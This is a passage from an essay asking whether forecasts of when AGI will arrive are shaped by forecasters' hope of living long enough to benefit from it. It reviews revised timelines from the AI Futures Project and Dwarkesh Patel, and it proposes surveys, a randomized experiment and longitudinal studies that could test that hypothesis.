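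The group has also moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it forecast superintelligence around 2034, later than in its original scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. People who needed AGI to arrive before they died would have had little reason to move the superintelligence date later.

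The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relied on similar evidence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he had thought this would take at least the better part of a decade. Besides METR's estimate, he cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. He was particularly impressed that an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and he argued that AI research has many well-defined problems of the kind that AI already solves in mathematics.

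Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the most important data, because Anthropic removed them from METR's public report, saying that competitors could use them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay published the same month, argues that standard tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. It reports that the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario had projected.

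A forecaster who cites measurements may still be thinking wishfully, since people can choose which measurements to trust. Someone longing for a cure might accept METR's estimate despite the missing data and dismiss the figures from OpenAI. Fear could have the same effect, because someone who wants governments to act has a reason to believe that time is short. But these forecasters have said which numbers influenced their forecasts, so critics can argue about the numbers without guessing at anyone's motives.

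Such early dates also make the weak version of the law almost impossible to test with forecasts of AGI. If AGI arrives in 2030, people who are 30 and 60 today will be 34 and 64. Both expect to be alive then, so neither needs to forecast an earlier date. Only people in their late seventies or older would still be tempted to do so.

### A study that could settle the question

AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. That would be easy to add to a survey, but people like Kokotajlo expect AGI soon and fear it, so the effects of hope and fear might cancel out. A better survey would ask people how much they want to live longer, what age they expect to reach without AGI, and when they expect medicine to stop ageing. Hope should affect the last answer most, and that date is still distant enough for people to disagree about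 whether they will live to see it.

The survey should also ask for the date of something that wouldn't save anyone's life, such as a permanent base on Mars, because some people are optimistic about all technology and some become more cautious with age. If hope shortens forecasts, people's forecasts for ageing should become shorter relative to their forecasts for Mars as they get older, especially among those who most want to live longer.

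An experiment would give stronger evidence, because researchers can't assign people an age but can change what they stand to gain. Experimenters could give participants over 55 the same description of a future treatment for ageing, but tell a random half that it would work at any age and the other half that it would work only if started before 40. Both groups would estimate when the treatment would arrive. If those it could save gave earlier dates, hope would be the most likely reason, since the groups would otherwise be alike. If individual forecasts typically differed from the average by 20 years, the experiment would need about 800 people to detect a 4-year difference reliably. Few AI researchers are over 55, so the experimenters might also have to recruit other scientists.

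Researchers could measure selection by asking computer science students when they expect AGI, once before they choose a speciality and again five years later. If those who went into AGI had already expected it sooner than their classmates did, selection would explain at least part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. If their forecasts shortened only after they joined the field, the cause would be something they learned or came to want there.

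Repeated forecasts from the same people would also test the strict version. Someone who sets the date by their own expected death should keep naming roughly the same year, say 2060, as they get older, whereas someone who always predicts AGI in 20 years would name 2046 in 2026 and 2056 in 2036.
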